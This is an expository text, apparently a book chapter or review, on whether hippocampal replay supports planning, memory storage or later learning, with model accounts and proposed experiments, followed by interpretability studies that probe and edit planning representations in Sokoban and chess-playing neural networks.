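Researchers can also add activity to chosen cells rather than remove it. In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) used one laser system to observe place cells in mice moving through a virtual environment and another to activate selected cells that represented places important to the task. Robinson describes the result as causal evidence that place cells support navigation and memory, because activating a small number of them was enough to bias what the mice did.

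The argument for planning needed evidence that the rest of the brain responds to the places that hippocampal cells represent, because replay could not guide choices otherwise. This result provides that evidence, since the response depended on which cells the light activated.

This does not show that the mice were thinking ahead, because a mouse whose cells for the reward site suddenly fire may behave as though it had already arrived. To plan, it would have to treat that activity as a possible future, separate from the present. Researchers could investigate this by activating the cells along a path in order, at the speed of replay, while the mouse is paused at a junction. If the mouse then chose that path more often, the sequence would be sufficient to influence its choice, but the mouse might simply be drawn to whatever the cells represent. A mouse that was planning should choose the path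 more often if it leads to food and less often if it leads to a dead end.

### An experiment with two paths

The same idea can be used to test whether the activity is necessary for the choice. Suppose a rat chooses between two paths from a start box. The right path always leads to five drops of milk. The left path leads to ten, but a barrier closes its far end on half of all days. Each morning the experimenter puts the rat at the far end of the left path, where it finds the way open or closed, and later carries it to the start box.

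During the last few seconds before the first choice, a decoder detects sequences along the left path and triggers pulses that interrupt them. On other days, it interrupts sequences along the right path instead, or delivers the same number of pulses after a delay. Suppose that a planning rat normally makes the better choice 90% of the time, and needs a left-path sequence to connect what it found at the far end with the left door. Without that sequence, it can rely only on its general experience. Both paths yield five drops on an average day, so the rat should take each about half the time.

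The first choice is also the only one the rat makes before learning the answer by running there. The experimenter can get a second such choice by closing a door behind the rat just after it turns, before it can learn anything about the path, and carrying the rat back to the start.

| Intervention and test | Planning | Memory storage | General disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sequences suppressed, left path open: first choice | Left choices fall from 90% to about 50% | No change | More errors |
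| Left sequences suppressed, left path closed: first choice | Left choices rise from 10% to about 50% | No change | More errors |
| Right sequences suppressed: first choice | No change | No change | As many errors as when left sequences are suppressed |
| Second choice a few minutes later, without suppression | Normal | Little or no change | Normal once activity recovers |
| Choice later in the day, with no new visit to the far end | Normal | More errors if left sequences were suppressed | Normal |
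| Left sequences suppressed only after the first choice: choice later in the day | Normal | More errors | Normal |

The first two rows provide the strongest test. Without left-path sequences, a planner would miss that the left path has improved on one kind of day and worsened on the other, so it should choose left less often on the first and more often on the second. If the sequences merely pulled the rat to the left, suppressing them would reduce left choices on both kinds of day. The right path never changes in this task, so right-path sequences carry no new information and a planner can do without them. A general disturbance should cause errors whichever path the decoder targets.

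If the interval between the rat's visit to the far end and its first choice is too short, the memory of the barrier may still depend on replay, and suppression could spoil the first choice by damaging that memory. The second choice would help to detect this, since a rat with a damaged memory should still be confused after suppression has stopped. If the interval is too long, replay during rest might update the rat's stored predictions before the test begins, and suppression would then have no effect.

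Decoder errors would weaken the result. Suppose the rat produces three left-path sequences before each choice, the decoder detects each one with a probability of 0.8, and the rat can plan with just one sequence intact. All three would be suppressed on only 0.8³, or 51%, of trials. On days when the left path is open, left choices would then fall from 90% to about 70%, instead of to 50%. The experimenter would need about 62 first choices with suppression and 62 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller drop at the usual 5% threshold, compared with about 20 of each if the decoder detected every sequence. With one first choice a day, eight rats would need more than two weeks for this comparison alone, even if the differences between rats were negligible.

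Another weakness is that a decoder can pick out left-path sequences, but a pulse to the commissure silences the whole hippocampus for about 100 milliseconds, which also blocks any right-path sequence that would have come next. Suppressing right-path sequences on other days partly balances this. Using light to silence only the cells for the left path would be more precise, but Roux's results suggest that it might also move those cells' place fields. The researchers would have to map the fields again after the test to check that the rat had lost a sequence and not part of its map.

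## Deciding between planning, memory storage and later learning

Replay may help an animal make its current choice, preserve its memories, or improve its later choices. It may also be a by-product of how the hippocampus tracks position. No one has yet blocked the replay of one path while sparing the other just before a rat chooses, so researchers have to judge these accounts by how well each explains the existing recordings. Each account now has a working computer model, so researchers can see what each one has to assume.

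### Imagining a path before acting

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) gives the most explicit account of replay as planning. Its artificial network of 100 units moves around a grid of 16 squares with walls and a hidden reward. Each time the network finds the reward, it starts again from a random square and has to get back to the reward. After 20 seconds, the walls and the reward change.

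At each step, the network can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or imagine a path, called a rollout, which takes 120. In a rollout, it picks a move in its usual way, predicts where that would lead, and repeats this from there for up to eight moves or until it reaches the place where it predicts the reward to be. It then receives the imagined moves as extra input, along with whether they reached the goal. A rollout takes time and adds no new information about the maze, so the network has to learn when one is worthwhile.

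After eight million training episodes, the researchers fixed the network's connections and tested it. It chose a rollout on about 30% of steps, most often when it was far from the goal or had just arrived at a new starting square. Forcing it to do more rollouts before setting off, up to at least 15, shortened its route to the goal. This benefit was much smaller when the researchers withheld the results of the rollouts, so extra processing time was not the main reason for it.

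The network became more likely to take the first step of a rollout that reached the goal and less likely to take the first step of one that missed it. The rollouts being compared started from the same square and the same internal state, with everything else identical, so the rollout must have caused the change. Researchers cannot yet do this experiment in rats.

The comparison with people is weaker. Ninety-four people did the same task online, and they too paused longer when they were far from the goal or had just been moved. Their thinking times had a correlation of 0.19 with the network's probability of choosing a rollout, but a stronger correlation, 0.27, with distance to the goal. Controlling for distance reduced the first correlation to 0.07, which corresponds to about half a percent of the variation in thinking times. The researchers did not record brain activity, so the pauses could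 have involved any kind of thought.

The team reanalysed 37 sessions of rats in the maze with changing barriers. They counted a replay as successful if it reached Home without crossing a wall. A rat's next move matched the first step of a replay more often when the replay was successful. On trips to unpredictable wells, where the rat could not know which replays were successful, the difference was not significant (p = 0.129).

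This pattern is consistent with the network's predictions, but a rat that simply knows the way Home would also produce it. Suppose the route Home starts to the north and the rat goes north 90% of the time, whatever it has replayed. Nearly all successful replays start north, so about 90% of them match the rat's next move. If unsuccessful replays start north or south equally often, only 50% match.

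To avoid this problem, the researchers looked at stops with at least three replays. If each replay improves the rat's plan, later replays should reach Home more often than earlier ones, even though the rat has not moved. Later replays did reach Home more often, but only the third differed significantly from the first (p = 0.009; for the second, p = 0.068).

The selection of stops could also produce this result. Suppose each replay has a 30% chance of reaching Home and the rat ends its replays as soon as one does. In any stop with a third replay, the first two must have missed Home, while the third still has a 30% chance of reaching it. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but answer that the rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway, so they had little reason to stop replaying early. They add that a rat that did stop on finding a route would also be using replay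 to plan.

The model therefore shows that something like replay could guide a choice within a fraction of a second, through the network's ongoing activity and without changing its connections. But the researchers built in the ability to imagine paths, so the model is not evidence that rats have it. A planner also might not need replay-like sequences, as in Jensen's later theory that the prefrontal cortex fills in a whole path at once.

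### Replay as the upkeep of memory

Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, explain many of the same recordings with a model that has no goals and calculates no values. The model comes from research on how people recall word lists, where remembering one word tends to bring back the words next to it.

The model links each place to a context, which is a fading record of the places that came before it. In a simplified version, a rat runs past four places, A, B, C and D. At each step the context keeps half of what it held and adds the new place, so the contexts are:

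- at A: A
- at B: B + ½A
- at C: C + ½B + ¼A
- at D: D + ½C + ¼B + ⅛A

The model calculates how strongly one place brings back another by multiplying the matching parts of their contexts and adding the results. D overlaps with C by 0.66, with B by 0.31 and with A by 0.13. If the rat rests at D, the most likely sequence is therefore D, C, B, A, which is a reverse replay. If it rests at A, the most likely sequence is A, B, C, D. The model starts most waking replays near the animal's location, so it produces reverse replay at the end of a track and forward replay at the beginning. This pattern once suggested that one kind of replay was for learning and the other for planning.

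The model explains much of the remaining evidence with two further assumptions. First, new or rewarding experiences form stronger links, so they recur more often in replay. Second, the model suppresses places the animal has visited many times, because otherwise the best-learned memories would be replayed most, become stronger still and crowd out the others. Replay can therefore favour places the animal has recently neglected, as it did in the eight-arm maze and when rats changed their preference between two rewards. Each replay also slightly strengthens the links it uses, which helps preserve the memory.

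Zhou and colleagues used the same settings for all their simulations, which makes it less likely that they tuned the model to each result. But they aimed to reproduce each experiment's general pattern, not its exact numbers. They also did not model the inhibition that would suppress familiar places, and they say its biological basis is still uncertain. Their explanation of why rats replay places they avoid depends on this inhibition, so it needs to be tested separately.

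### Gain and need

On the third account, replay teaches the animal something that it will use later. The best-known version is a theory that Mattar and Daw published in 2018. It treats each step of a replay as a small lesson, in which the animal revisits a place s and an action a in memory and updates the action's stored value:

Q(s,a) ← r + γV(s′)

As before, r is the reward, γ is the discount and V(s′) is the value of the place where the action leads. Experience updates cached values in much the same way, but replay can do it without the animal moving. An animal has far more memories than time to replay them, so Mattar and Daw asked which lesson would be the most useful at each moment. Their answer was the one with the highest priority:

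priority = gain × need

Gain is the extra reward the animal can expect on each visit to s because the lesson has changed what it does there:

gain = Σₐ [π_new(a|s) − π_old(a|s)] × Q_new(s,a)

π_old and π_new are the probabilities of choosing each action before and after the replay, and Q_new is the action's updated value. Need is the expected number of future visits to s, with later visits counting for less. It is the same as M in the successor representation. If the rat is certain to pass a junction once, six steps from now, the junction's need is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

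Suppose a replay raises the chance that the rat takes an action worth 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, and the alternative is worth 0. The gain is (0.9 − 0.5) × 1 + (0.1 − 0.5) × 0 = 0.4. If the need is 0.5, the priority is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The same gain at a place the rat will rarely visit, with a need of 0.05, has a priority of 0.02. A junction just ahead may have a need of 0.9, but if the rat already chooses well there and the gain is 0.01, the priority is 0.009.

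This rule produces sequences by itself. When a rat finds unexpected food at the end of a corridor, the most useful update is to the value of the last step. Once that value rises, it becomes useful to update the step before it, and so on back to the start, which produces a reverse replay. Before a run, need is greatest for the places just ahead, so replay tends to run forwards. Under this rule, planning a route and learning from a reward are the same operation at different times.

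The rule also predicts that bad news will prompt little replay unless the rat can use it to make better choices. If food disappears from one end of a track and the rat has nowhere better to go, the gain from learning about the loss is close to zero. If the rat receives a shock there, the gain is high, because the rat can stay away. This would explain why rats replay a shock zone they then avoid. The rule also fits an experiment by Ambrose and colleagues (2016), in which reverse replay became more common when the reward at one end of a track quadrupled and less common when it was removed, while forward replay changed little. A simpler rule that triggers replay after any surprise would have predicted more replay in both cases.

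These results are less decisive than they once seemed, because Zhou and colleagues reproduce the main effects of reward without calculating any values. They also object that an animal could not know how useful a replay would be before doing it. Mattar and Daw had acknowledged this. Their theory describes the ideal order of replay, which a real brain would need some shortcut to approximate.

Zhou and colleagues also object that the theory predicts replay of whatever is relevant to the present goal, whereas rats often replay other places. But food never moved during a task in Mattar and Daw's simulations, while in the eight-arm maze it moved repeatedly. A rat in the maze might benefit from remembering an old goal in case the food returned there, so the theory could account for these replays if it included uncertainty. Almost any replay could then count as useful for some possible future, however,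 so researchers would have to calculate gain and need before looking at the recordings.

Replay might store directions instead of values, as Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025) propose in *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*. Some cells near the hippocampus fire when an object lies at a certain distance and direction from the animal. When a rat finds food, replay could use this information to store "the food is three steps south" for a place the rat is not currently visiting. The next time the rat gets there, it can recall which way to go.

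In simulations, an artificial agent that used such directions navigated new arrangements of walls and rewards without further training, while an agent that knew only its own location failed. Bakermans and colleagues also found support in two sets of rat recordings. After replays that started from a newly discovered landmark, new place fields appeared at places the replays had represented. When the landmark moved, a new field appeared at the same distance and direction from it as before. This is good evidence that replay changes the map, but it does not show that the rats used the new fields to choose a path.

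### Sequences from noise

A network can produce replay even when nothing in its training requires it, whereas all three accounts so far assume that replay has a use. Krishna and colleagues (2024) proved that a noisy network trained only on path integration should replay its experience when it has no input. Path integration is estimating position by adding up one's own movements, as an animal can do in the dark. *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay* (Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk, 2026) builds on this proof.

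Noise constantly pushes the network's activity away from the pattern for its true position. To stay accurate, the network has to learn which patterns are typical and push its activity back towards them. When the input stops, the noise and the correction both continue. In each short time step Δt, the activity r then changes by

Δr = σ²Δt ∇log p(r) + ση

Here p(r) is how often each pattern occurred when the network was tracking its position, and ∇log p(r) points towards more typical patterns. The last term, ση, is the noise. Suppose the activity of a single unit had a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 5 and a variance of 4. If noise pushes the activity up to 9, ∇log p(r) is −(9 − 5)/4 = −1, so the correction pulls it back down. In a whole network, this process is called Langevin sampling. Noise keeps moving the activity and the correction keeps it close to familiar patterns, so it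 drifts along paths that resemble real ones.

The proof depends on strong assumptions, including that the distribution of activity stays the same over time. Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026), in *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay*, show that this assumption fails even for a simple journey from one place to another, because typical patterns differ between the start and the end. The correction then has to change during the journey, which makes it harder to learn.

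Unlike replay in animals, the basic network's replay also tends to get stuck around a few familiar places and runs no faster than the original experience. Making units less responsive after they have been active, as in the models of theta sweeps, helps the network explore but slows replay further. Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore added momentum, so that each change in activity carries over part of the previous one. With both additions, replay covered more of the environment and ran faster.

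The researchers made these additions after training, so compressed replay did not emerge from learning to track position. They suggest that real neurons could produce momentum if their dendrites, the branches that receive input, responded to how fast the input was changing. This has not yet been tested in the hippocampus.

These simulations show how replay could arise as a by-product, so the existence of replay does not establish its purpose. A sequence that follows a sensible path through the maze may show only that the hippocampus has learned what normally happens there, although a brain could still make use of such a sequence.

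### What would count against each account

The table treats each account in its simplest form, as though replay had only one role.

| Account | What a replay should change | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning now | The choice the animal is about to make | Choices that need a new route are just as good when the replays before them are blocked |
| Memory storage | How well the animal later remembers the path, whatever its value | Food loses its value elsewhere, and replay of the path to it changes before the rat runs there again |
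| Learning for later | Later choices at the places replayed | Replay stays common where no change of choice could bring more reward |
| By-product | Nothing the animal does | Blocking replay of one place changes behaviour there and nowhere else |

The result in the last row has already been found for sleep. Disrupting rats' replay of one of two environments impaired their memory of the goals in that environment but not in the other, so at least some replay is more than a by-product. This supports memory storage but doesn't rule out learning for later, because a rat that lost an updated value for a goal might also fail to go there.

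The results from the eight-arm maze and from disrupting waking ripples nearly count as evidence against planning, but don't, because the maze required no new route and the disruption left some replay intact.

The memory account has had no direct test of this kind. When rats' preference between two rewards changed, replay shifted too, but by then the rats had also changed how often they visited each reward. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to devalue the food away from the maze and record replay before the first new run. The learning account is the hardest to refute, because it is difficult to rule out that replay could improve some future choice.

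### A dispute about facts or about a word

In *Awake replay*, van der Meer and Bendor (2025) also suggest two functions for waking replay other than guiding choices as rats make them. It may train circuits outside the hippocampus for later behaviour, and it may tag certain memories so that sleep strengthens them first. Their preferred view therefore combines the memory storage and later learning accounts.

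According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site, Mattar and Daw's 2026 review *Planning in the Brain: It's Not What You Think It Is* describes the brain as using simulations to train itself for future flexibility, often well before a decision. In this account, replay helps other brain areas absorb the hippocampal map so that they can decide faster later.

The two reviews seem to agree about much of what replay does. Van der Meer and Bendor describe it as offline learning, which they contrast with a direct role in decisions, while Mattar and Daw describe it as a form of planning. This part of their dispute is about the meaning of "planning". By the definition used here, a rat that updates its values during a rest and consults them an hour later is not planning when it chooses, because it is relying on stored values, even though it used a model of the world to update them. The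 directions in Bakermans and colleagues' model fall into the same category.

Researchers still disagree about whether a replay can change the choice that immediately follows it. Jensen and colleagues predict that it can, while van der Meer and Bendor doubt that it does so to any important extent. This is a question of fact that no definition of planning can settle. Researchers are not split into fixed camps, since Mattar helped develop both the 2018 theory and the network that simulates paths before moving.

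The difference would matter most when an animal learns something relevant shortly before it must choose. Suppose a rat, kept at the far end of a corridor, learns that a tone sounds whenever the barrier there closes. Later, in the start box, it hears the tone either two seconds or ten minutes before the doors open. If replay only prepares the animal for later choices, the rat should often choose the closed corridor after two seconds and do better after ten minutes. If replay supports planning at the time of the choice, the rat should do well after either delay, and disrupting replay during the two seconds should make it choose worse.

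Even a good choice after two seconds could come from learning rather than planning. Two seconds is long enough for several replays, and each could update a stored value that the rat then used. Jensen and colleagues doubt that the brain can change its connections that quickly, so their network keeps the result of a rollout in its ongoing activity. If connections can change that fast, the only remaining difference between learning and planning would be whether the brain holds the answer in its connections or in its activity for a second or two.

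### Replay before a choice and after its outcome

The first three accounts could all be true if replay did different things at different times. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues tested this in 24 people using magnetoencephalography (*Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, 2023). The participants learned two "worlds", each with two paths. Each path was a fixed series of three pictures that ended in 0 to 9 points, and the number of points changed gradually from trial to trial. Trials switched between the two worlds at random.

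Each world also had two starting screens, which offered the same two paths but used different shapes to represent them. Suppose someone chooses a diamond and wins 9 points. The next trial in that world may show the other screen, where a pentagon leads to the same path. Someone who knows the structure would choose the pentagon, but someone relying on cached values for the shapes would have learned nothing about it. The participants made full use of the structure, since their last reward affected their next choice about equally whether the screen was the same or different.

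Before a choice, the recordings contained forward sequences, with about 70 milliseconds between one picture and the next. Sequences for the current world were stronger when the starting screen had changed since the last visit (p = 0.0004), which is when knowledge of the structure was most useful. Sequences for the other world showed no such relation. After people had seen their points, replay was stronger for paths they had recently visited less often, as expected if replay protects memories that are at risk of fading.

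The researchers chose which delays to analyse by looking at all the paths together, before relating replay to behaviour, so they could not pick whichever delay gave the best correlation. Both effects came from the same people doing the same task, so differences in training or equipment cannot explain why one appeared before the choice and the other after it.

The result before the choice is only indirect evidence of planning. Wimmer and colleagues combined replay of the two paths in the current world, so the comparison shows that replay increased when planning was useful, but not that it determined which path people chose. Their classifiers recognised the pictures on the paths but not the shapes on the starting screens. When the screen changed, people had to work out which shape led where, and the measured sequences did not include that step. People also responded more slowly on those trials,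 so extra effort or attention could have strengthened the sequences.

The result after feedback fits memory storage better than the simplest version of Mattar and Daw's theory of gain and need. The newest information was about the path the person had just taken, so updating that path should have brought the most gain. There was no new information about a path the person had not visited for a while. The theory could explain why such a path was replayed if it allowed for forgetting, since refreshing a fading memory might prevent a bad choice later, but the theory would then be close to the memory account.

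The task may have affected when people planned. They could not predict which world would come next, so it made sense to wait for the starting screen before thinking about the options. If the next trial were predictable, people might plan straight after feedback. The division between planning before a choice and memory storage afterwards may therefore not hold in every task.

*The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect hippocampal sequences to have several uses. If the hippocampus contains a model that can generate possible experiences, the same kind of sequence can serve as a prediction for a decision or as training data for the rest of the brain. Researchers would then be unable to tell from the sequence alone which use it had, however accurately they decoded it.

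To distinguish planning, memory storage and later learning, researchers would have to measure what changes in the brain areas that receive hippocampal replay. If a rat is planning, replaying a path that turns out worse than expected should weaken prefrontal activity for that path before the rat moves. If it is learning for later, the stored value of the replayed places should change, and the effect should appear when the rat next chooses there. If replay is only preserving a memory, the rat should remember the path better without becoming more or less inclined to take it.

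## Applying the tests to artificial networks

Researchers can record only a small sample of an animal's cells, so they rarely see how the rest of the brain responds to a replay. In an artificial neural network, they can record every unit, rerun the same moment as often as they like, and change one piece of activity while leaving the rest alone. This lets them turn the six questions about planning into procedures they can run on the network.

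Suppose researchers have trained a network to walk through mazes. It receives a map showing the walls and one piece of food, and chooses one step at a time.

1. Is the signal more than chance? Before the network sets off, the researchers train a probe to read its future route from its activations, and then score the probe on new mazes. They compare it with a predictor that sees only the map.

2. Is it more than structure that was already there? They train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network, whose connections are still random.

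3. Does it relate to the next choice? They check, maze by maze, whether the network takes the route that the probe reads out, and include mazes in which it goes wrong.

4. Does it follow the goal and changes in the map? They move the food or close a corridor, and check that the readout changes before the network has walked the new route.

5. Does altering it alter choice in the way its content predicts? They replace the representation of one route with that of another. The network should then take the second route, not just perform worse.

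6. Are rival explanations excluded? A network that follows a rule of thumb, such as heading for the nearest gap, may also have a predictable route. If it is planning, extra computation before the first step should improve the route, and its connections should contain some model of where each move leads.

### What a probe has to beat

Most of the studies below use linear probes. For each possible answer k, such as "the route ends at the left goal", a linear probe multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results:

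score(k) = w(k) · g

Here g is the list of activations and w(k) is the list of weights for that answer. The answer with the highest score wins.

If a network always makes the same choices on the same map, the map determines its whole route. A powerful enough predictor could then find the route by solving the maze itself, and its success would reveal nothing about the network. Researchers therefore use linear probes, which can do little more than read out what the network has already computed.

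Even a linear probe can succeed without finding a plan. Suppose that 90% of the routes from a certain position end at the same goal. A probe that uses only the position can score 90% by always predicting that goal. If a probe trained on the network's activations scores 92%, it is right on 920 of 1,000 test mazes. Those could be all 900 ordinary routes and 20 of the 100 exceptions, which would be weak evidence that the network represents its destination, or 850 ordinary routes and 70 exceptions, which would be much stronger evidence. Researchers therefore need a separate score for the exceptions, on which a probe that uses only the position would score zero.

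An untrained network can be a stronger baseline than the map alone, because even random connections combine information from different parts of the map in ways a linear probe may be able to use. For a fair comparison, the probe on the untrained network should predict the trained network's routes. The untrained network would wander, so no probe could predict that network's own routes well.

### Reading a plan in a box-pushing puzzle

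In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Guez and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban using only rewards, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. This training is called model-free, but the term describes only the training method, so the network may still have learned to plan.

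The network behaved as if it planned. It learned from relatively little data and could handle more boxes than it had seen in training. Its solve rate also rose by 4.7% when it received the opening position ten times before its first move. A large collection of rules of thumb might produce similar behaviour, so later researchers looked inside the network.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network of the same design on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. It solved 97.3% of new levels. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times per move.

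The researchers guessed that the network might store its plan as a map. They trained two probes for each square. One predicted the direction from which the agent (the network or program that chooses actions) would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for that square in one layer.

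On most squares the correct answer is "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each answer, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds, and macro F1 is the average over the five answers. That probe would score zero on four of the five, so its macro F1 couldn't exceed 0.2.

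For box pushes, the published scores average 0.93 for a probe given the second layer's activations at a square, and 0.25 for a probe given only what is on the square. When both probes were also given the eight neighbouring squares, the averages were 0.95 and 0.52. A predictor given more of the board would presumably narrow the gap further. But adding the neighbours barely helped the probe that used activations, so the activations at each square already contained the relevant information.

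The study lacked an untrained network as a control. Its random baseline used random probes on the trained network instead. Snapshots taken after every million steps of training partly make up for this, because the probes' scores rose early in training and then improved slowly. But each score refers to the agent's own behaviour at that stage, so some of the rise could have come from the agent becoming more predictable.

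Bush and colleagues used the same method to test whether the network stored its plan as a list of actions, such as "left in one step, up in two steps". Probes that read a whole layer predicted these actions only slightly better than probes that read the board. The network therefore seems to store its plan as directions tied to locations on the board, without an explicit list of when it will follow each one.

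### More time to think, and new walls

If the network searches for a route, extra updates before its first move should improve the plan. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates. The decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour better as the updates went on. This improvement could just mean the activity was settling, so they also built levels in which search should take longer.

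In these levels, a box stands at the entrance to a corridor, next to a target, and another box and target lie at the far end. The obvious first move, pushing the first box onto the target next to it, blocks the corridor, so the agent has to take the far end into account before it moves. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed three when the corridor was 14 squares long. The decoded plans grew backwards from the far end by a few squares at a time, so a longer corridor would be expected to require more steps.

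The researchers also changed the map during play. In five published examples, a wall appeared after the first move and blocked the planned route, and the decoded plan changed to a route around it each time. In another five, a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route. The plan changed in three of these but not in the other two. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may stop searching once it has a complete route. Adding a wall is a version of the detour test, except that the network can see the barrier when it chooses, while a rat has to remember it. All ten examples are illustrations from purpose-built levels, so they don't show how often the network succeeds in general.

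### Editing the arrows

A probe's weights can also serve to change a plan. To make the network represent a square as "down", for example, the researchers added the weights for "down" to that square's activations:

g′ = g + w(down)

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without intervention, it took the short one. They added "never" to the squares of the short path and the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent took the long path and still solved the level. In another 200 levels, they tried to make it push a box along a longer route.

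| Layer edited | Long path for the agent (random edit) | Long route for a box (random edit) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| Second | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| Third | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random edits added vectors of similar size from untrained probes. Their success rates varied widely between probes, which shows that a disturbance with no intended content can sometimes push the agent onto the long path. This is why the comparison matters, but the gap between random edits and those from trained probes is large, especially for boxes in the third layer. Each set of 200 levels consisted of 25 designs in eight orientations, so the levels were less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

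Much of the edit's effect on the agent's own path came from marking the short path as "never", and success fell sharply without this part. The edit is still specific to one path, but it changes the agent's movements more by ruling out the short path than by specifying a new route.

Some edits improved the agent's performance, which is harder to explain as the effect of a general disturbance. The team built another 200 levels with a corridor that the agent blocked every time unless it had extra computation steps. When they added an arrow for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, the agent solved levels that it had always failed. The edit in effect supplied the part of the plan that the network had not had time to compute.

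The effect of these edits depended on the layer. In the second layer, the arrow for stepping into the corridor worked well, but the arrow for the box did no better than a random edit. In the third layer, the box arrow worked much better than the stepping arrow. A nine-layer version of the network also showed that a plan can be easy to read in a layer where changing it has little effect. Probes read box plans slightly more accurately from its eighth layer than from its sixth, but edits to those plans worked far better in the sixth.

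### Finding the planning procedure in the connections

A probe may rely on activity that merely accompanies the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) identified the plan without a probe, in another network of the same design trained on boards of ten by ten squares. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found 59 that hold parts of the plan. A channel for pushing right, for example, is active on the squares where the agent will later push a box to the right.

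To test whether the network depends on these path channels, they erased what the channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute their activity from its other inputs. The solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference is not due only to the number of channels.

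They also tried to change the agent's next action on 10,000 moves. Editing the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on a probe. For the channels that hold the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. These channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test included moves when it was. Editing the channels for the immediate next action worked almost every time, but this is weak evidence of planning, because a network without a plan would also need somewhere to hold its next action.

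The most important result concerns the connections, which show how the network builds a route:

1. The board starts short path segments at the boxes and the targets.
2. Connections between neighbouring squares extend these segments forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines but can also turn.
3. At an obstacle, activity becomes negative. This spreads back along the segment and erases its last few steps, so that another route can take over.
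4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels inhibit each other until the stronger one wins.

When the researchers cut the connections between the channels for down and right, both routes stayed active. They also made the connections that extend a path 1.4 times as strong. The network could then solve a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on smaller boards.

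The connections that extend a path encode where a box will be after each push, so the network has learned part of a model of the game. Its method resembles the spacetime attractor that Jensen and colleagues proposed for the prefrontal cortex, in that both work from both ends of the route. This method is much closer to planning than using a cached value, because the network combines facts about single moves into a route for a board it has never seen.

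The Sokoban network evaluates routes more crudely than a textbook planner, because its path channels do not add up the small penalty for each step. It usually takes short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately, so it was not specific to one training run.

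### Looking ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for planning in a network that gets only one pass through its layers, whereas the Sokoban network can refine its plan over many updates. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible games. The researchers removed the search and studied the network alone, which gives every legal move a probability. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

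In one of Jenner and colleagues' chess puzzles, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses activation patching to test whether a chess network represents future moves. The researchers ran the network on a position and on a copy with one small change, such as an extra piece. They then ran it on the original position again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position. If the correct move became less probable, the original activations had contained information that the network needed.

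The effect of patching depends on the change made to the board. The researchers chose changes that greatly altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected a smaller, weaker network. A change that affected both networks might just have altered an obvious feature of the board, such as an attacked queen.

The effect was measured in log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of the correct move. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would end lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The comparison excluded that square, the square where the first move would end, and the square that had been changed. Patching whichever of the other 61 squares had the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

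Another experiment showed how this information reaches the first move. Networks of this type contain attention heads, components that pass information between squares. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. In one head of the twelfth layer, Jenner and colleagues set to zero only the weight that passes information from the third move's destination square to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds fell by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

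A simple probe could also identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, in positions where the network had found a single best line. This is more impressive than the same accuracy in the maze example, because a chess position usually offers dozens of moves and no single move is right 90% of the time. But tactical puzzles have recognisable patterns, so the patching experiments are better evidence that the network uses the future move.

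The network also has attention heads that follow the legal moves of particular pieces, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. These heads could help the network work out what a piece could do after moving. They amount to a partial model of the game, like the connections that extend paths in Sokoban.

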